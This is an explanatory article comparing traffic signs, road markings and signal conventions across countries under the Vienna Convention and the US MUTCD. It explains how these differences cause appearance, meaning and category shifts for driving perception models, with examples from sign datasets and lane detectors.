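# How traffic signs, road markings and traffic-light positions differ between countries, and what that does to driving perception

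## What signs, markings and signals do, and the two systems behind them

Traffic signs, road markings and traffic lights, which engineers call traffic control devices, give road users orders, warnings and directions in a visual code. Every country has its own version of that code. Self-driving cars, and driver-assistance systems that show the speed limit or brake for a red light, recognise these devices using cameras and perception models, which are programs trained on labelled images to locate and identify objects. A perception model learns the code of the countries its training images came from, so part of what it learned may be wrong in another country.

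In much of Latin America, for example, a round white sign with a red rim and a black arrow means that drivers must go the way the arrow points. Most of Europe uses a white arrow on a blue disc for the same order. In Europe, a red rim on white marks a prohibition or restriction, and the French sign that bans a turn has the same rim and a black arrow, with a red bar across it. A model trained on French images can therefore distinguish a Chilean "turn right" sign from "no right turn" only by the missing bar.

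### How a driving system reads a device

Signs are fixed plates that a system can usually read from one clear camera frame. Markings are the lines, arrows and words on the road surface, which the system has to follow over some distance despite wear, shadow and other traffic. Signals change, so the system must read them repeatedly, and where a flashing lamp has its own meaning, it must compare frames over time.

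Reading any of these devices takes four steps. Detection locates the device in the image, marking a sign or lamp with a box or a painted line with a curve. Classification assigns it a category from a fixed list, the label set. The system then links the device to a lane and a movement, which for traffic lights is called signal relevance. For example, a speed limit hung over the left lane does not apply to a car in the right lane, and a green arrow for turning traffic does not apply to cars going straight. Finally, the planner, the software that chooses speed and path, acts on the rule that goes with the category. Some newer systems train a single network to handle everything from camera to steering, so the steps have no separate outputs to inspect, but the car still has to get all four right.

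Crossing a border can cause errors at any of these steps. A detector that has seen only triangular warning signs may miss a yellow diamond, or the classifier may mislabel it. If the home country puts traffic lights at the stop line, the system may link a light beyond the junction to the wrong lane. The planner may also apply the home country's rule to a sign that the model named correctly, an error that a test scoring only names would count as a success.

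### The Vienna Convention and the MUTCD

Most of the world's designs draw on two documents. One is the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a UN treaty that followed earlier agreements going back to Paris in 1909. Governments negotiated it in Vienna in October and November 1968, and it came into force on 6 June 1978, a year after the fifteenth state had ratified or joined. The official status record, the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, lists 75 parties. Twelve of the 35 signatories never ratified, among them the United Kingdom, Spain, Mexico and Brazil. British and Spanish signs still largely follow the Convention's designs, so the list of parties is only a rough guide to which countries use them.

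The main design idea, set out in Article 8 of the original text of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1978), is that each class of sign has its own shape and colours, and symbols replace words wherever possible. A driver who has never seen a particular sign can therefore still tell a warning from a prohibition. A perception model can benefit from the same regularity in a new country, as long as that country follows it.

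The other document is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the US national standard. It is older than the Convention, with a first edition from 1935, and the current eleventh edition came out in December 2023. The Federal Highway Administration publishes it, and federal law requires compliance on all roads open to public travel. States may write their own manuals if these substantially conform to the MUTCD, and they have two years to adopt changes. MUTCD signs rely more on words than the Convention's, and the standard warning sign is a yellow diamond.

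The two systems have a shared history. The United States hosted UN sign trials in Ohio, Virginia, Minnesota and New York in 1951, but in 1953 it declined to join the protocol then on offer, partly because the states control most American roads. The 1971 MUTCD still adopted the red give-way sign and the no-entry disc, though it put the disc on a square backing and added the words DO NOT ENTER. Other imports failed, including the symbol for a disappearing lane, which American drivers saw as a milk bottle and safety experts ridiculed as the "Rain Ahead" sign.

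Roughly, the world divides like this:

| What the roads follow | Where |
|---|---|
| The Vienna Convention, as a party | Nearly all of continental Europe, Russia, India, Iran, Pakistan, Viet Nam, the Philippines, Morocco, Nigeria and others |
| Convention designs, without ratification | United Kingdom, Spain |
| The MUTCD or a national standard close to it | United States, Canada, Australia |
| A regional manual | Central America (derived from the MUTCD); ten countries in southern Africa (derived from Convention designs) |
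| A mixture | Japan, Malaysia, Cambodia, Thailand, Indonesia, New Zealand, much of South America |

### Why two parties to the Convention can still differ

When the Convention has a sign for a message, Article 3 requires parties to use that sign, but they need not adopt every sign. For messages without a Convention sign, they may design their own within the general system. They may also modify a symbol if they keep its essential characteristics. In several places, the 1968 text also let a country choose between two models, provided it used the same one throughout its territory.

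The United Nations records which warning and stop signs each government chose. Almost all chose the triangle for warnings. Chile, though a party to the Vienna Convention, chose the diamond, so its warning signs look American. Bahrain, Cuba, Pakistan, San Marino and Senegal chose a round stop sign with a red triangle inside it instead of the octagon. Some of these entries may be badly out of date. *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a thread on the forum of the mapping project OpenStreetMap, names only Cuba and Pakistan as countries that abolishing the round stop sign would affect. A developer would have to check recent street images to see which stop signs these countries use now.

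Parties can also enter reservations, which are formal statements that they will not apply a given provision, or will apply it differently. Austria's reservation allows the green light to flash to warn that the green phase is about to end. A model trained where green never flashes may classify the signal as plain green and miss the warning, or classify it as out of order if the image is captured between flashes. Türkiye reserved the right to flash red on the minor road and amber on the major one when there is little traffic.

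Other reservations keep a sign's appearance but change what it requires of drivers. In the United Nations' notice *Switzerland* (2026), the Swiss government reserves the right to attach a 20 km/h speed limit to the sign for a residential zone. According to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a no-entry sign showing a car and a motorcycle applies in Finland to all power-driven vehicles, which would include lorries. A model trained in a neighbouring country might recognise both signs, but the planner would still need the Swiss or Finnish rule.

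### The 2025 replacement text

Some of this leeway has just disappeared, at least on paper. An expert group at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose road safety forum oversees the Convention, compared the treaty with the signs of 36 parties. UNECE's *Final report* (2021) lists more than thirty inconsistencies and inaccuracies. One concerns the red-rimmed sign from Latin America. The Convention allowed mandatory signs to use the colours of prohibitory signs, and the group recommended keeping only white symbols on blue. It also wanted the rule that each country must choose one option to cover background colours.

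Lithuania and Luxembourg then proposed a complete new text, and UNECE's road safety forum adopted it. The United Nations sent its *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025) to all parties on 12 May 2025. An amendment passes unless a third of the parties, in this case 25 of 75, reject it or ask for a conference within twelve months. Only Chile and the Netherlands objected, so the United Nations' *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026) declared the text accepted and set 12 November 2026 as the date it enters into force for the other 73 parties.

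Chile gives procedural reasons and also objects to individual designs, according to the United Nations' notice *Chile* (2025). Its government doubts that the amendment procedure can replace an entire treaty, and it points out that Chile is not a member of UNECE, where the technical discussions took place. On one priority sign, the new text makes the two arrows equally wide, but Chile thinks a thicker arrow shows the duty to give way more clearly. There is less information about the Netherlands. A contributor to the OpenStreetMap thread reports that the Dutch agree in principle and need more time, and the Dutch government's *Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals* gives no entry date for any part of the kingdom. Both states can still accept later.

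The new text drops the round stop sign and the red-rimmed mandatory sign. It also renumbers the signs, so that "A, 1 a" becomes "A-01.1", for example, and any label set built on the old codes needs a conversion table. These changes do not themselves remove any existing signs from the road. Chile has opted out, and most other Latin American countries are not parties, so a model meant for the region will need to recognize the red-rimmed arrow for years to come. Lithuania co-sponsored the new text but still accepted it with four reservations, according to the United Nations' notice *Lithuania* (2026). They cover a flashing green light, a green-arrow plate beside the red light, a modern train on a level-crossing sign, and a pedestrian crossing marked by two rows of rectangles instead of the usual zebra stripes.

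### Three kinds of shift and the basic experiment

In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. For traffic control devices, it helps to identify exactly what has changed.

In an appearance shift, the same message has a different design. A German triangle and a Chilean diamond, for example, both warn of a danger ahead. A meaning shift occurs when signs that look alike have different meanings, as with the red-rimmed disc that marks a prohibition in France and a command in Chile. A category shift brings in devices that the training labels don't cover. For a model trained on data from a country without green-arrow plates, one such device is Lithuania's plate, which lets drivers turn right on red after they have stopped and checked that the way is clear. If the detector picks up the plate at all, an ordinary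 classifier can only label it as something else.

Meaning shift is probably the most dangerous of the three, because the image looks normal and the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence. The 1968 Convention seems to reflect a similar worry about human drivers. It gave parties fifteen years to replace signs that did not conform to its system, but only four to replace or supplement signs that looked like the Convention's but meant something different.

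The basic experiment for measuring such effects is to train a model on images from country A, then test it on new images from A and on images from country B. The usual score is Top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first choice of category is right. The drop in score from A to B is a first estimate of how much changing country reduces accuracy.

It is only a first estimate, because the images from B may simply be harder. To check, researchers can train another model on B and test it on B. If Acc(A→B) stands for the accuracy of a model trained on A and tested on B, the drop splits into two parts:

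Acc(A→A) − Acc(A→B) = [Acc(A→A) − Acc(B→B)] + [Acc(B→B) − Acc(A→B)]

In an invented example, the model from A scores 95% in A and 80% in B, while the model from B scores 85% in B. If the two training sets are similar in size and quality, 10 points of the 15-point drop would be due to the harder test and 5 to the foreign training.

If researchers score only the categories that both label sets contain, the test doesn't measure category shift. If the annotators in B label signs by their appearance instead of their local meaning, the test doesn't measure meaning shift either, and an answer that could send a car the wrong way counts as correct.

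Datasets from two countries usually also differ in camera, resolution, mounting height and choice of scenes, and any of these can lower a model's accuracy even where the signs are identical. Scores will also differ for reasons unrelated to the country if one team labels every small, distant sign and the other labels only the large ones, or if the two teams separate similar categories differently.

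## Comparing two countries' signs and matching their categories

Before researchers can test a model trained on country A's signs with images from country B, they have to decide which of B's signs correspond to which of A's labels. They need a list of each country's signs and a rule for pairing them. Compiling the lists takes judgement because official manuals are incomplete, and choosing the rule takes judgement because two signs can match in meaning, appearance, both or neither.

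### Drawing up the inventory

A comparison naturally starts with each country's official manual or traffic regulation. A useful inventory gives each sign one row listing its code, name, shape, background colour, border, symbol, any words or numbers, the unit, and the plates that may hang below it. The row should also state the rule as an instruction to a driver, because the name alone may not make clear who must do what, or where the rule ends.

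The comparison table also needs rows for old designs. Ireland, for example, used to mark compulsory turns with the red-ringed arrow used in Latin America before it switched to the blue disc, and some of the old signs may still be standing.

The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) already provides much of the information needed for the United States. It lists the regulatory signs by name and code, with their sizes on each type of road. A speed limit sign measures 24 by 30 inches on an ordinary single-lane road and 48 by 60 inches on a freeway. Electronic versions need separate entries because a lit prohibition sign has a white symbol on black inside the red ring, while the painted version has a black symbol on white.

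Researchers can also take pictures straight from the manual. For *Automated Road Asset Data Collection and Classification using Consumer Dashcams*, Sieverts, Obata and colleagues cut the sign drawings out of the US manual's PDF files, which gave them 608 categories. Most of the signs in a manual are rare on the road. Their hand-labelled dashcam images from Tennessee contained 1,578 signs but only 98 of the categories, and the median category among those 98 had four examples.

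The drawings also show only one version of details that vary on real signs. In the training images that Sieverts and colleagues generated from them, every speed limit sign showed 50 mph and every steep hill sign showed a gradient of 8%. An inventory should therefore mark which parts of a sign can change.

Even a complete manual does not cover every sign. FHWA lets state and local agencies invent new word signs without a trial if they use the standard shape and colour for that type of sign. Ertler, Mislej and colleagues (2019) report in *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* that many other countries have no complete public catalogue. They instead collected thousands of template drawings from Wikimedia Commons. For each photographed sign, a neural network listed the most likely drawings first, and annotators picked the one that matched.

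### Shapes and colours in the two systems

In the US, a sign's shape alone often identifies it. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reserves the octagon for STOP, the downward-pointing triangle for YIELD, the circle for the advance warning of a railway crossing, and the sideways pennant for no-passing zones. Diamonds are used for warnings. Regulatory signs are rectangular unless FHWA's manual specifies another shape, and most have black text or symbols on white. Signs banning turns have a red ring with a bar, but the sign itself is a white square.

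The Vienna Convention, a United Nations text of 1968, uses circles far more. Prohibitions, including speed limits, are white or yellow discs with a red border. Orders are blue discs with a white symbol. Warnings are either upward-pointing triangles with a red border or yellow diamonds. The give-way sign is a downward-pointing triangle with a red border and no symbol.

Several Convention signs break the pattern. The no-parking sign has a blue background inside its red ring. The sign that ends a prohibition is a pale disc with a dark diagonal band and no red. The priority-road sign is a yellow or orange diamond surrounded by a white band and a black rim, and a detector trained only on American signs could easily misclassify it as a warning sign.

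The red bar is also an unreliable way to identify a ban. Governments may leave it off signs that ban one class of vehicle, so a bicycle in a red ring means "no cycling" with or without a bar. A bus in a plain red ring bans buses in Europe, but in Latin American countries that use red rings for orders as well as bans, it can be a command to bus drivers.

The table compares eight messages in five countries. China and Ireland have not joined the Convention, though both use many of its designs.

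| Message | United States | Germany | China | Japan | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend ahead | Yellow diamond | White triangle, red border | Yellow triangle, black border | Yellow diamond | Yellow diamond |
| Children or school | Yellow-green pentagon | White triangle, red border | Yellow triangle, black border | Yellow diamond | Yellow diamond |
| Stop | Red octagon, STOP | Red octagon, STOP | Red octagon, 停 | Red triangle pointing down, 止まれ | Red octagon, STOP |
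| Give way | Red-bordered triangle, YIELD | Red-bordered triangle, no word | Red-bordered triangle, 让 | A similar triangle with 徐行 means "drive slowly" | Red-bordered triangle, YIELD |
| Speed limit 50 | White rectangle, SPEED LIMIT 50 (mph) | Red ring, black 50 (km/h) | Red ring, black 50 (km/h) | Red ring, blue 50 (km/h) | Red ring, black 50 with "km/h" |
| No left turn | White square; red ring and bar over an arrow | No such sign; a blue disc shows the permitted directions | Red ring and bar over an arrow | No such sign; a blue disc shows the permitted directions | Red ring and bar over an arrow |
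| Must turn right | White rectangle, arrow and ONLY | Blue disc, white arrow | Blue disc, white arrow | Blue disc, white arrow | Blue disc, white arrow |
| Motorway directions | White on green | White on blue | White on green | White on green | White on blue |

No two of the five columns are the same. Japan's stop sign would be the hardest to recognize for a model trained on signs from any of the other four countries, because it isn't an octagon and older plates have no Latin letters.

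### Words, units, plates and the side of the road

American signs such as DO NOT PASS have no symbol, so a model must read the text or learn the whole plate as a picture, and neither transfers well to a country with another language. The Convention still allows some words, such as STOP in English or the national language, so Spanish-speaking countries may write PARE or ALTO on the same octagon. Where the national script isn't Latin, place names should appear in both scripts.

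Units are easy to overlook because signs often omit them. The Convention asks for speeds in the country's usual unit but makes printing the unit optional. British and German signs for a limit of 50 look almost identical, but the British one means 50 mph, or about 80 km/h. Ireland prints "km/h" under the number, which gives a model a cue at the border with Northern Ireland, where limits are in miles per hour. Weight limits have a similar problem. US signs use the short ton, about 907 kg, without distinguishing it from the metric tonne.

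A supplementary plate can alter the rule on the sign above it. On the Convention's standard plates, "500 m" can mean the distance to a hazard or the length of the affected stretch, depending on the arrows around it. The US inventory has an EXCEPT RIGHT TURN plaque for stop signs and separate speed plaques for trucks and for night-time. A system that reads a truck plaque as an ordinary speed limit will apply the wrong limit to a car. Plates therefore need their own labels and a link to the sign they modify.

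Countries that drive on the left also reverse some symbols. Roundabout arrows run clockwise, and on the Convention's no-overtaking sign the red and black cars swap places. UNECE's expert group found the rules on this unclear and proposed sorting the affected signs into those a country must reverse for left-hand traffic, those it may reverse for that reason, and those it may reverse anywhere. A mirrored roundabout sign can be matched to the original because it has the same meaning, but a mirrored "turn left" sign can't, because it means "turn right".

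### Differences within the Convention

Austria, Sweden and France are all parties to the Convention, but a model trained in one of them would still encounter different-looking signs in the others. Warning and prohibition signs have a white background in Austria and France and a yellow one in Sweden. Each country also has its own typeface, and France and Sweden write destinations in capitals, while Austria uses upper and lower case.

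The same colour can even have different meanings in two Convention countries. White on green marks motorway directions in Sweden, but in France it marks main routes that are not motorways, and French motorway signs are blue. A system that infers road type from the colour of direction signs using one country's rules would misclassify roads in the other.

UNECE's group compared each Convention drawing with examples from individual countries and checked whether the national versions kept the symbol's essential characteristics. Its report is a good model for an inventory. The group accepted bicycles of various designs and aeroplanes that point down. It objected to road humps drawn in threes, Swedish countdown panels for level crossings, and the French tram symbol, which includes the tracks and has the wrong shape of current collector on the roof.

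The group also rejected the modern train that Croatia, Luxembourg, Serbia and three other countries use in place of the steam engine, partly because drivers might mistake it for a bus or tram. The group had no comprehension tests of the different train symbols, so this is expert opinion about human drivers. Other details may well cause a neural network to misread a sign. For instance, the rules allow a yellow background, but it changes far more pixels than a third hump does.

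### Matching the categories

Suppose that a model has labels from Germany and a developer wants to use it in Ireland. For each Irish sign, the developer can go through four steps:

1. Write down what the sign requires of a driver, including any number, unit and plate.
2. Search the German labels for the same requirement.
3. Search the German designs, separately, for the same shape, colours and main symbol.
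4. Compare the results of the two searches.

If the searches by message and by look return the same label, the label can stay. If only the search by message succeeds, the sign has the same message but looks different, which is an appearance shift. The label can stay, but the model needs pictures of the new design. If neither search succeeds, the sign has no counterpart and needs a new label.

The remaining case is the meaning shift, where the search by look returns a label with the wrong message. The search by message may also succeed here, but with a different label, so step 3 is needed even after step 2 finds a match. A developer who stopped at step 2 would pair the red-ringed arrow with the blue disc and miss its resemblance to a turn ban.

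Here are ten Irish signs:

| Irish sign | German label with the same message | German label with the same look | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, red octagon | Stop | Stop | Same message, same look |
| Yield, red-bordered triangle | Give way | Give way | Same message, same look |
| 50 km/h, red ring | Speed limit 50 | Speed limit 50 | Same message, same look |
| Turn left, blue disc | Turn left | Turn left | Same message, same look |
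| Bend ahead, yellow diamond | Bend ahead (triangle) | None | Same message, different look |
| Children, yellow diamond | Children (triangle) | None | Same message, different look |
| Roadworks, orange diamond | Roadworks (triangle) | None | Same message, different look |
| Main-road directions, white on green | Main-road directions (black on yellow) | None | Same message, different look |
| Rural speed limit, pale disc with dark diagonal lines | Speed limit 60 | End of all restrictions | Same look, different message |
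| No left turn, red ring and bar | None | None | No counterpart |

Four of the ten signs match fully, four have the same meaning but a different design, one looks the same but means something else, and one has no counterpart. The ten were chosen to show every outcome, so their proportions are not an estimate for Irish roads. An estimate would need to cover the whole inventory and weight each sign by how often drivers see it.

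The rural speed limit sign is the main concern because Germany and Ireland use the same design for different rules. In Germany, it ends earlier speed limits and overtaking bans, so a car on an ordinary road outside a town may then go up to 100 km/h. In Ireland, it sets a limit of 60 km/h, usually on a narrow country lane. The Irish sign comes with a plate that reads SLOW, but a German label set has no category for the English word. A system that correctly applied the German label to the Irish sign could therefore drive 40 km/h too fast.

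Some of the results depend on how strict the developer is. Ireland writes YIELD inside the give-way triangle and Germany does not, so a stricter comparison would move that sign to "different look". The turn ban could also change category, because the German disc with arrows pointing ahead and right has the same effect as "no left turn" at a simple crossroads but might not at a junction with five arms. Two careful teams could therefore count the same ten signs differently, so anyone who publishes a match should state which differences they tolerated.

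Each German label also needs to be checked against the Irish signs, because some, such as the priority-road label, have no use in Ireland. The priority-road sign, a yellow square standing on one corner, is the German design closest to an Irish warning diamond, so a model that still has this label may apply it to Irish warnings. A planner that acted on this mistake would plan as if other traffic would give way.

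### One label per message or one per design

Matched signs can still have separate labels. A German triangle and an Irish diamond that both warn of a bend could share one label because the message is the same, or have two because the designs differ.

Around 2015, Mapillary, which collects street photographs from its users, trained separate sign detectors for different regions. Its *Traffic Sign Updates* lists 75 classes for Australia, 82 for Brazil, 86 for Canada, 79 for Europe and 84 for the United States, or 406 in all, and announces more country-specific packages. Many of these classes must have overlapped, since an octagonal stop sign looks much the same in Canada and Australia.

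Two years later Mapillary gave up this plan. *Towards Global Traffic Sign Recognition* (2017), a Mapillary publication, points out that the tunnel warnings in Romania and the UK look almost the same. Separate networks for the two countries would learn the same thing twice, while one network with separate labels would have to learn tiny, unimportant differences. Mapillary instead put similar-looking signs from different countries into "appearance groups". By June 2018 the list had grown to 1,500 classes in over 100 countries, according to the company's *Building the Tools to Show Us the Way* (2018).

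In their dataset, Ertler and colleagues at Mapillary put signs with the same meaning in one class if they look similar and in separate classes if they look clearly different. Each label gives the sign's category, name and appearance group. For example, "warning--crossroads--g3" is the version of the crossroads warning that corresponds to the American one.

Labelling signs by message lets the planner act on the labels directly, but it causes errors when identical designs have different meanings. Suppose that 90% of the training images of the disc with diagonal lines come from Germany and 10% from Ireland, where the sign has a different meaning. If the images contain no clue to the country, the classifier can do no better than always choose the more common label, the German one. It would then be right about 90% of these images but wrong about every Irish sign. In general, if a share p of identical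 images has one label and the rest have another, the classifier's accuracy on them cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p.

Merging signs by message can also discard information from the image. If the American rectangle and the German disc both become "speed limit 50", the label passed to the planner doesn't show whether the limit is in mph or km/h. Reading 50 mph as 50 km/h would make a car drive at 31 mph and hold up traffic. The opposite mistake is worse, because the car would drive at 80 km/h on a street with a limit of 50.

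Labelling signs by their design avoids both problems in the classifier, because signs that look the same always get the same label. But the system then needs a second table that gives the rule for each design in each country, including the unit, and a way of knowing which country it is in. Mapillary's speed labels contain a number but no unit, so a British 50 mph sign and a German 50 km/h sign could share a label, and without the second table the unit error would return.

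The names in design labels can also mislead. Australia has a sign that ends the posted speed limit and returns drivers to the state's default, and its exact meaning varies by state. In the forum thread *Australian sign type not in database*, one contributor notes that it looks close to several existing Mapillary labels, including "end of prohibition". That label would fit the sign's appearance but only approximate the rule.

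Splitting signs by design also creates more classes with fewer examples in each, and some of the resulting mistakes are harmless. In *List of supported sign detections + own training data submission*, another Mapillary user tells Lars that STOP and PARE are two versions of the same sign, wherever they appear. A model that confuses them scores lower on a test of designs, but a car using it would still stop. Researchers who use design labels should therefore also report a score that treats such pairs as the same sign.

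For driving, it seems better to label signs by their design and keep national rules in a separate table, because the table can change without retraining the model. But the conversion from labels to national codes needs checking line by line. Mapillary's list of American equivalents assigns one US code to both steep ascents and steep descents, and one to traffic merging from either the left or the right. Converting a dataset to US codes and back would lose those distinctions.

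## Road markings: colours, patterns and how lane detection copes

A sign has a shape, a background, a border and usually a symbol, so two countries seldom use exactly the same design for different messages. Lines on the road vary in far fewer ways. They can be white or yellow, solid or broken, single or double, wide or narrow, and each country fits most of its lane rules into those combinations. As a result, the same marking often means different things in different countries.

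### What a yellow line means

In the United States, the colour of a line along the road depends on the traffic on either side of it. According to FHWA's *Markings* (2023), which is Part 3 of the MUTCD, a yellow line can do three things:

- divide traffic moving in opposite directions
- mark the left edge of a one-way street, a ramp or one side of a divided highway
- separate reversible lanes, or centre lanes that both directions share for left turns, from the other lanes

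In the United States, a white line divides traffic moving in the same direction or marks the right-hand edge of the road. Reversible roadways have white lines on both edges. Except in shared and reversible lanes, drivers should always have the yellow line on their left.

The Vienna Convention had no such rule in the version that applied until November 2026 and still binds Chile and the Netherlands. That version, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag inzake verkeerstekens* (1968), let countries paint their markings white, yellow or both. A country that used both had to give markings of the same class the same colour, but could choose the colour for each class.

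The United Nations' *Protocol on Road Markings* (1973), a European agreement with 31 parties, narrowed the choice to white, apart from yellow zigzags where parking is banned. Austria, Cyprus, Liechtenstein and Switzerland did not accept the white-only rule, and in 2023 Türkiye reserved the right to use yellow, according to Overheid.nl. Finland reserved the right to use yellow for the continuous line between opposing directions. That reservation is still on record, although Finland changed to white under a traffic law that took effect in 2020.

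Yellow therefore has several meanings around the world:

| Country | What a yellow line along the road usually means | What the American rule would make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, China, Norway | Opposing traffic on the other side | The same |
| Japan | Do not cross, either to overtake oncoming traffic's side or to change lanes | Opposing traffic on the other side, even between two lanes going the same way |
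| Germany | A temporary line, usually at roadworks, that replaces the white ones | A permanent centre line or left edge, with the old white lines still valid |
| United Kingdom | Limits on waiting or parking along the kerb | A centre line or left edge |

German practice follows a later addition to the Convention, under which temporary markings must differ in colour from permanent ones and take precedence over them. A German-trained system that applied this rule on an American freeway might treat the yellow left edge line as temporary and ignore all the white lane lines.

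The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a system with the American rule is following a lorry on a German country road with one lane in each direction. The line to its left is white and broken, which in the US would mean that the next lane runs the same way, but here that lane is for oncoming traffic. If the system pulls out at 100 km/h and an oncoming car is doing the same speed, the gap closes at about 56 metres per second, so a car 200 metres away would arrive in 3.6 seconds.

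Human drivers also use the oncoming lane to overtake, but they know that traffic may be coming towards them, so they check that the road ahead is clear and return to their own lane quickly. A system that mistakes the oncoming lane for an ordinary second lane might mainly check for cars coming up from behind, then stay there after overtaking.

On a British street, the same system could mistake the double yellow line by the left-hand kerb for an American centre line. It could also mistake the white line on the right, which has oncoming cars beyond it, for a divider between lanes going the same way.

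Few systems would rely on colour alone, since maps, direction signs and other cars also show which way a lane runs. The risk of mistaking a lane's direction is greatest on an empty road without a good map, where colour may be one of the few clues left.

### Solid, broken and double lines

The basic rule in both systems is that drivers may cross a broken line but should not cross a solid one. Where a solid line runs beside a broken one, both systems require each driver to obey the nearer line.

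Under Article 26 of the UN's 1968 Convention, drivers may not cross or straddle a continuous line, whether single or double. Under FHWA's rules in the United States, a single solid white line between lanes going the same way only discourages crossing, while a double line marks the strongest restriction. A planner that follows the American rule could therefore change lanes across a single solid line in a Convention country, where this is prohibited.

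The Convention recommends marking the edges of the road with continuous lines but exempts these lines from the ban on crossing. In a country that paints all its markings white, a solid centre line and a solid edge line can look identical, so the system has to work out from their position which one drivers must not cross. On American two-way roads, the centre line is yellow and the edge lines are white, so colour helps to tell them apart.

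Some combinations of colour and pattern used in one country have no counterpart in another. The US MUTCD forbids a single solid yellow centre line on a two-way road, so a model trained only on correctly painted American roads would never have seen such a line marking the centre, as it used to in Finland.

### Dash patterns

FHWA recommends broken lines with 10-foot strokes and 30-foot gaps, or a similar ratio. A dotted lane line, which warns that the lane's function is about to change, has 3-foot strokes and 9-foot gaps. Both patterns are one-quarter paint, so a lane-detection system has to measure stroke length to tell them apart.

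The Convention instead relies on the ratio of strokes to gaps. A broken line that warns of a solid line or a danger ahead must have much shorter gaps relative to its strokes than an ordinary lane line. On the approach to a solid line, the strokes should be two to three times as long as the gaps, and this pattern should continue for at least 50 metres. Ordinary strokes can be 2 to 10 metres long outside towns and as short as 1 metre inside them. A 1-metre stroke is close to the 3-foot stroke of the American dotted line, so a US-trained classifier might mistake an ordinary town lane line for a warning that the lane is about to end or turn off.

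The pattern also affects how much paint a detector can see. The table shows the amount along one line in the 30 metres ahead of a car. German motorways use 6-metre strokes and 12-metre gaps. The third pattern is one of those in a note to the list of national lane markings in *Regulation No 130* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2014), which covers lane departure warning systems.

| Pattern | Stroke and gap | Share painted | Average paint in 30 m | Range, depending on the car's position |
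|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broken line | 3.05 m and 9.14 m | 25% | 7.5 m | 6.1 to 9.1 m |
| German motorway lane line | 6 m and 12 m | 33% | 10 m | 6 to 12 m |
| Dense broken line on a faster road | 6 m and 2 m | 75% | 22.5 m | 22 to 24 m |

The average is the stroke length divided by the combined length of one stroke and one gap, multiplied by 30. For the US line, that is 3.05 ÷ 12.19 × 30, or 7.5 metres.

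The German line has a third more paint on average, but its gaps are longer, at 12 metres compared with about 9 in the US. Longer gaps matter because nearby paint fills much more of the image than distant paint. For a camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 3-metre stroke covers about 105 rows of pixels if it starts 5 metres away, but only about five if it starts 27 metres away.

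A detector that works on single frames might lose the line at regular intervals in a country with longer gaps between dashes. A detector that combines frames is less affected, because a car travelling at 100 km/h crosses a 12-metre gap in 0.43 seconds.

Line widths vary less. A normal American line is 4 to 6 inches (about 10 to 15 centimetres) wide, and the Convention recommends at least 10 centimetres. Under the Convention, the gap in a double line should be 10 to 18 centimetres, but with 6-inch American lines it can reach 12 inches (about 30 centimetres). A filter designed for the narrower gap might report the wider double line as two separate lines.

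### Stop lines, crossings and studs

Stop lines are similar under the Convention and in the United States. The Convention recommends a width of 30 centimetres and allows 20 to 60, while American stop lines are normally 12 to 24 inches wide (about 30 to 60 centimetres). Under the Convention, a broken line across the lane or a row of triangles pointing at the driver shows where to give way. The US also uses triangles.

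Pedestrian crossings differ more. Under the Convention, they should preferably have broad stripes parallel to traffic (a zebra), with each stripe and space together measuring 1 to 1.4 metres. Many American crossings have only two white lines across the road from kerb to kerb. A detector trained on zebras may miss these or mistake them for a pair of stop lines. Europe has exceptions too, as Lithuania's reservation about crossings marked by two rows of rectangles shows. That design resembles the two rows of squares that the Convention recommends for cyclists.

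The colours of raised markers and reflective studs also differ between countries. In the US, a driver who sees red markers is either going the wrong way or looking at an escape ramp for runaway trucks. In Britain, red studs mark the left-hand edge of the road and are visible to drivers going the right way. A system that applied the American meaning in Britain at night could falsely detect that it was driving against the traffic.

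### How a detector finds a line

Lane detection began with rules that engineers wrote by hand. Berriel, de Aguiar and colleagues (2018), in *Ego-Lane Analysis System (ELAS)*, describe a system of this kind from Brazil, which they tested on more than 15,000 frames from over 20 scenes. It first converts the image to greyscale, then looks for narrow strips that are brighter than the road on both sides. One of its filters compares the brightness x of each pixel with the brightness a and b of two pixels at equal distances to the left and right:

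y = 2x − (a + b) − |a − b|

The filter's response, y, is twice the difference between the pixel's brightness, x, and that of the brighter of its two neighbours. If the line has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt on both sides has 80, y is 240, a strong response. If the pixel lies just inside a large patch of brightness 200, with 80 on one side and 200 on the other, y is zero. The filter therefore responds to a painted line but not to the edge of a concrete slab.

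The system filters the image for pixels that stand out clearly from the road surface and fits straight lines to them. It uses these lines to estimate the lane close to the car, then fits a flexible curve to follow the lane further ahead. The filter's spacing has to be wider than a double line, so even this simple filtering step depends on each country's marking dimensions.

Converting an image to greyscale also removes the colour that distinguishes a centre line from a lane line in the US. For example, the standard conversion gives a brightness of about 180 to both a yellow line with red, green and blue values of 230, 180 and 40 and a slightly worn white line with 180 for all three. The filter would find both lines equally well, but its output could not be used to tell them apart.

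The parts of the system that read symbols depend even more on the country. Berriel and colleagues matched each candidate against eight arrows from the Brazilian manual and labelled poor matches "unknown". Their crossing detector relies on regularly spaced stripes, so it would probably not recognise an American crossing made of two lines. They note that countries with different rules would need an adapted version.

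Learned detectors rely on patterns from labelled images instead of hand-set thresholds. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main types. Some label every pixel as lane or background, while others divide the image into rows and predict where each line crosses each row. A third type starts from a set of candidate lines and adjusts them, and a fourth predicts the parameters of a curve. Newer systems place the lines in three dimensions or draw them directly onto a map seen from above.

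These models can use the whole scene, so they can often continue a line behind a car or across a worn patch. But this also lets them learn local conventions. If every training road has a solid line at both edges and gaps of 9 metres, the model may rely on those features even though no engineer chose them, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones it relies on.

### Finding a line and reading its type

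As with signs, a system can find a line and still get its type or the local rule wrong. Many lane datasets test only whether the system finds the line. The labels in TuSimple and CULane, two of the most widely used, give the position of each line but not its colour or whether it is broken.

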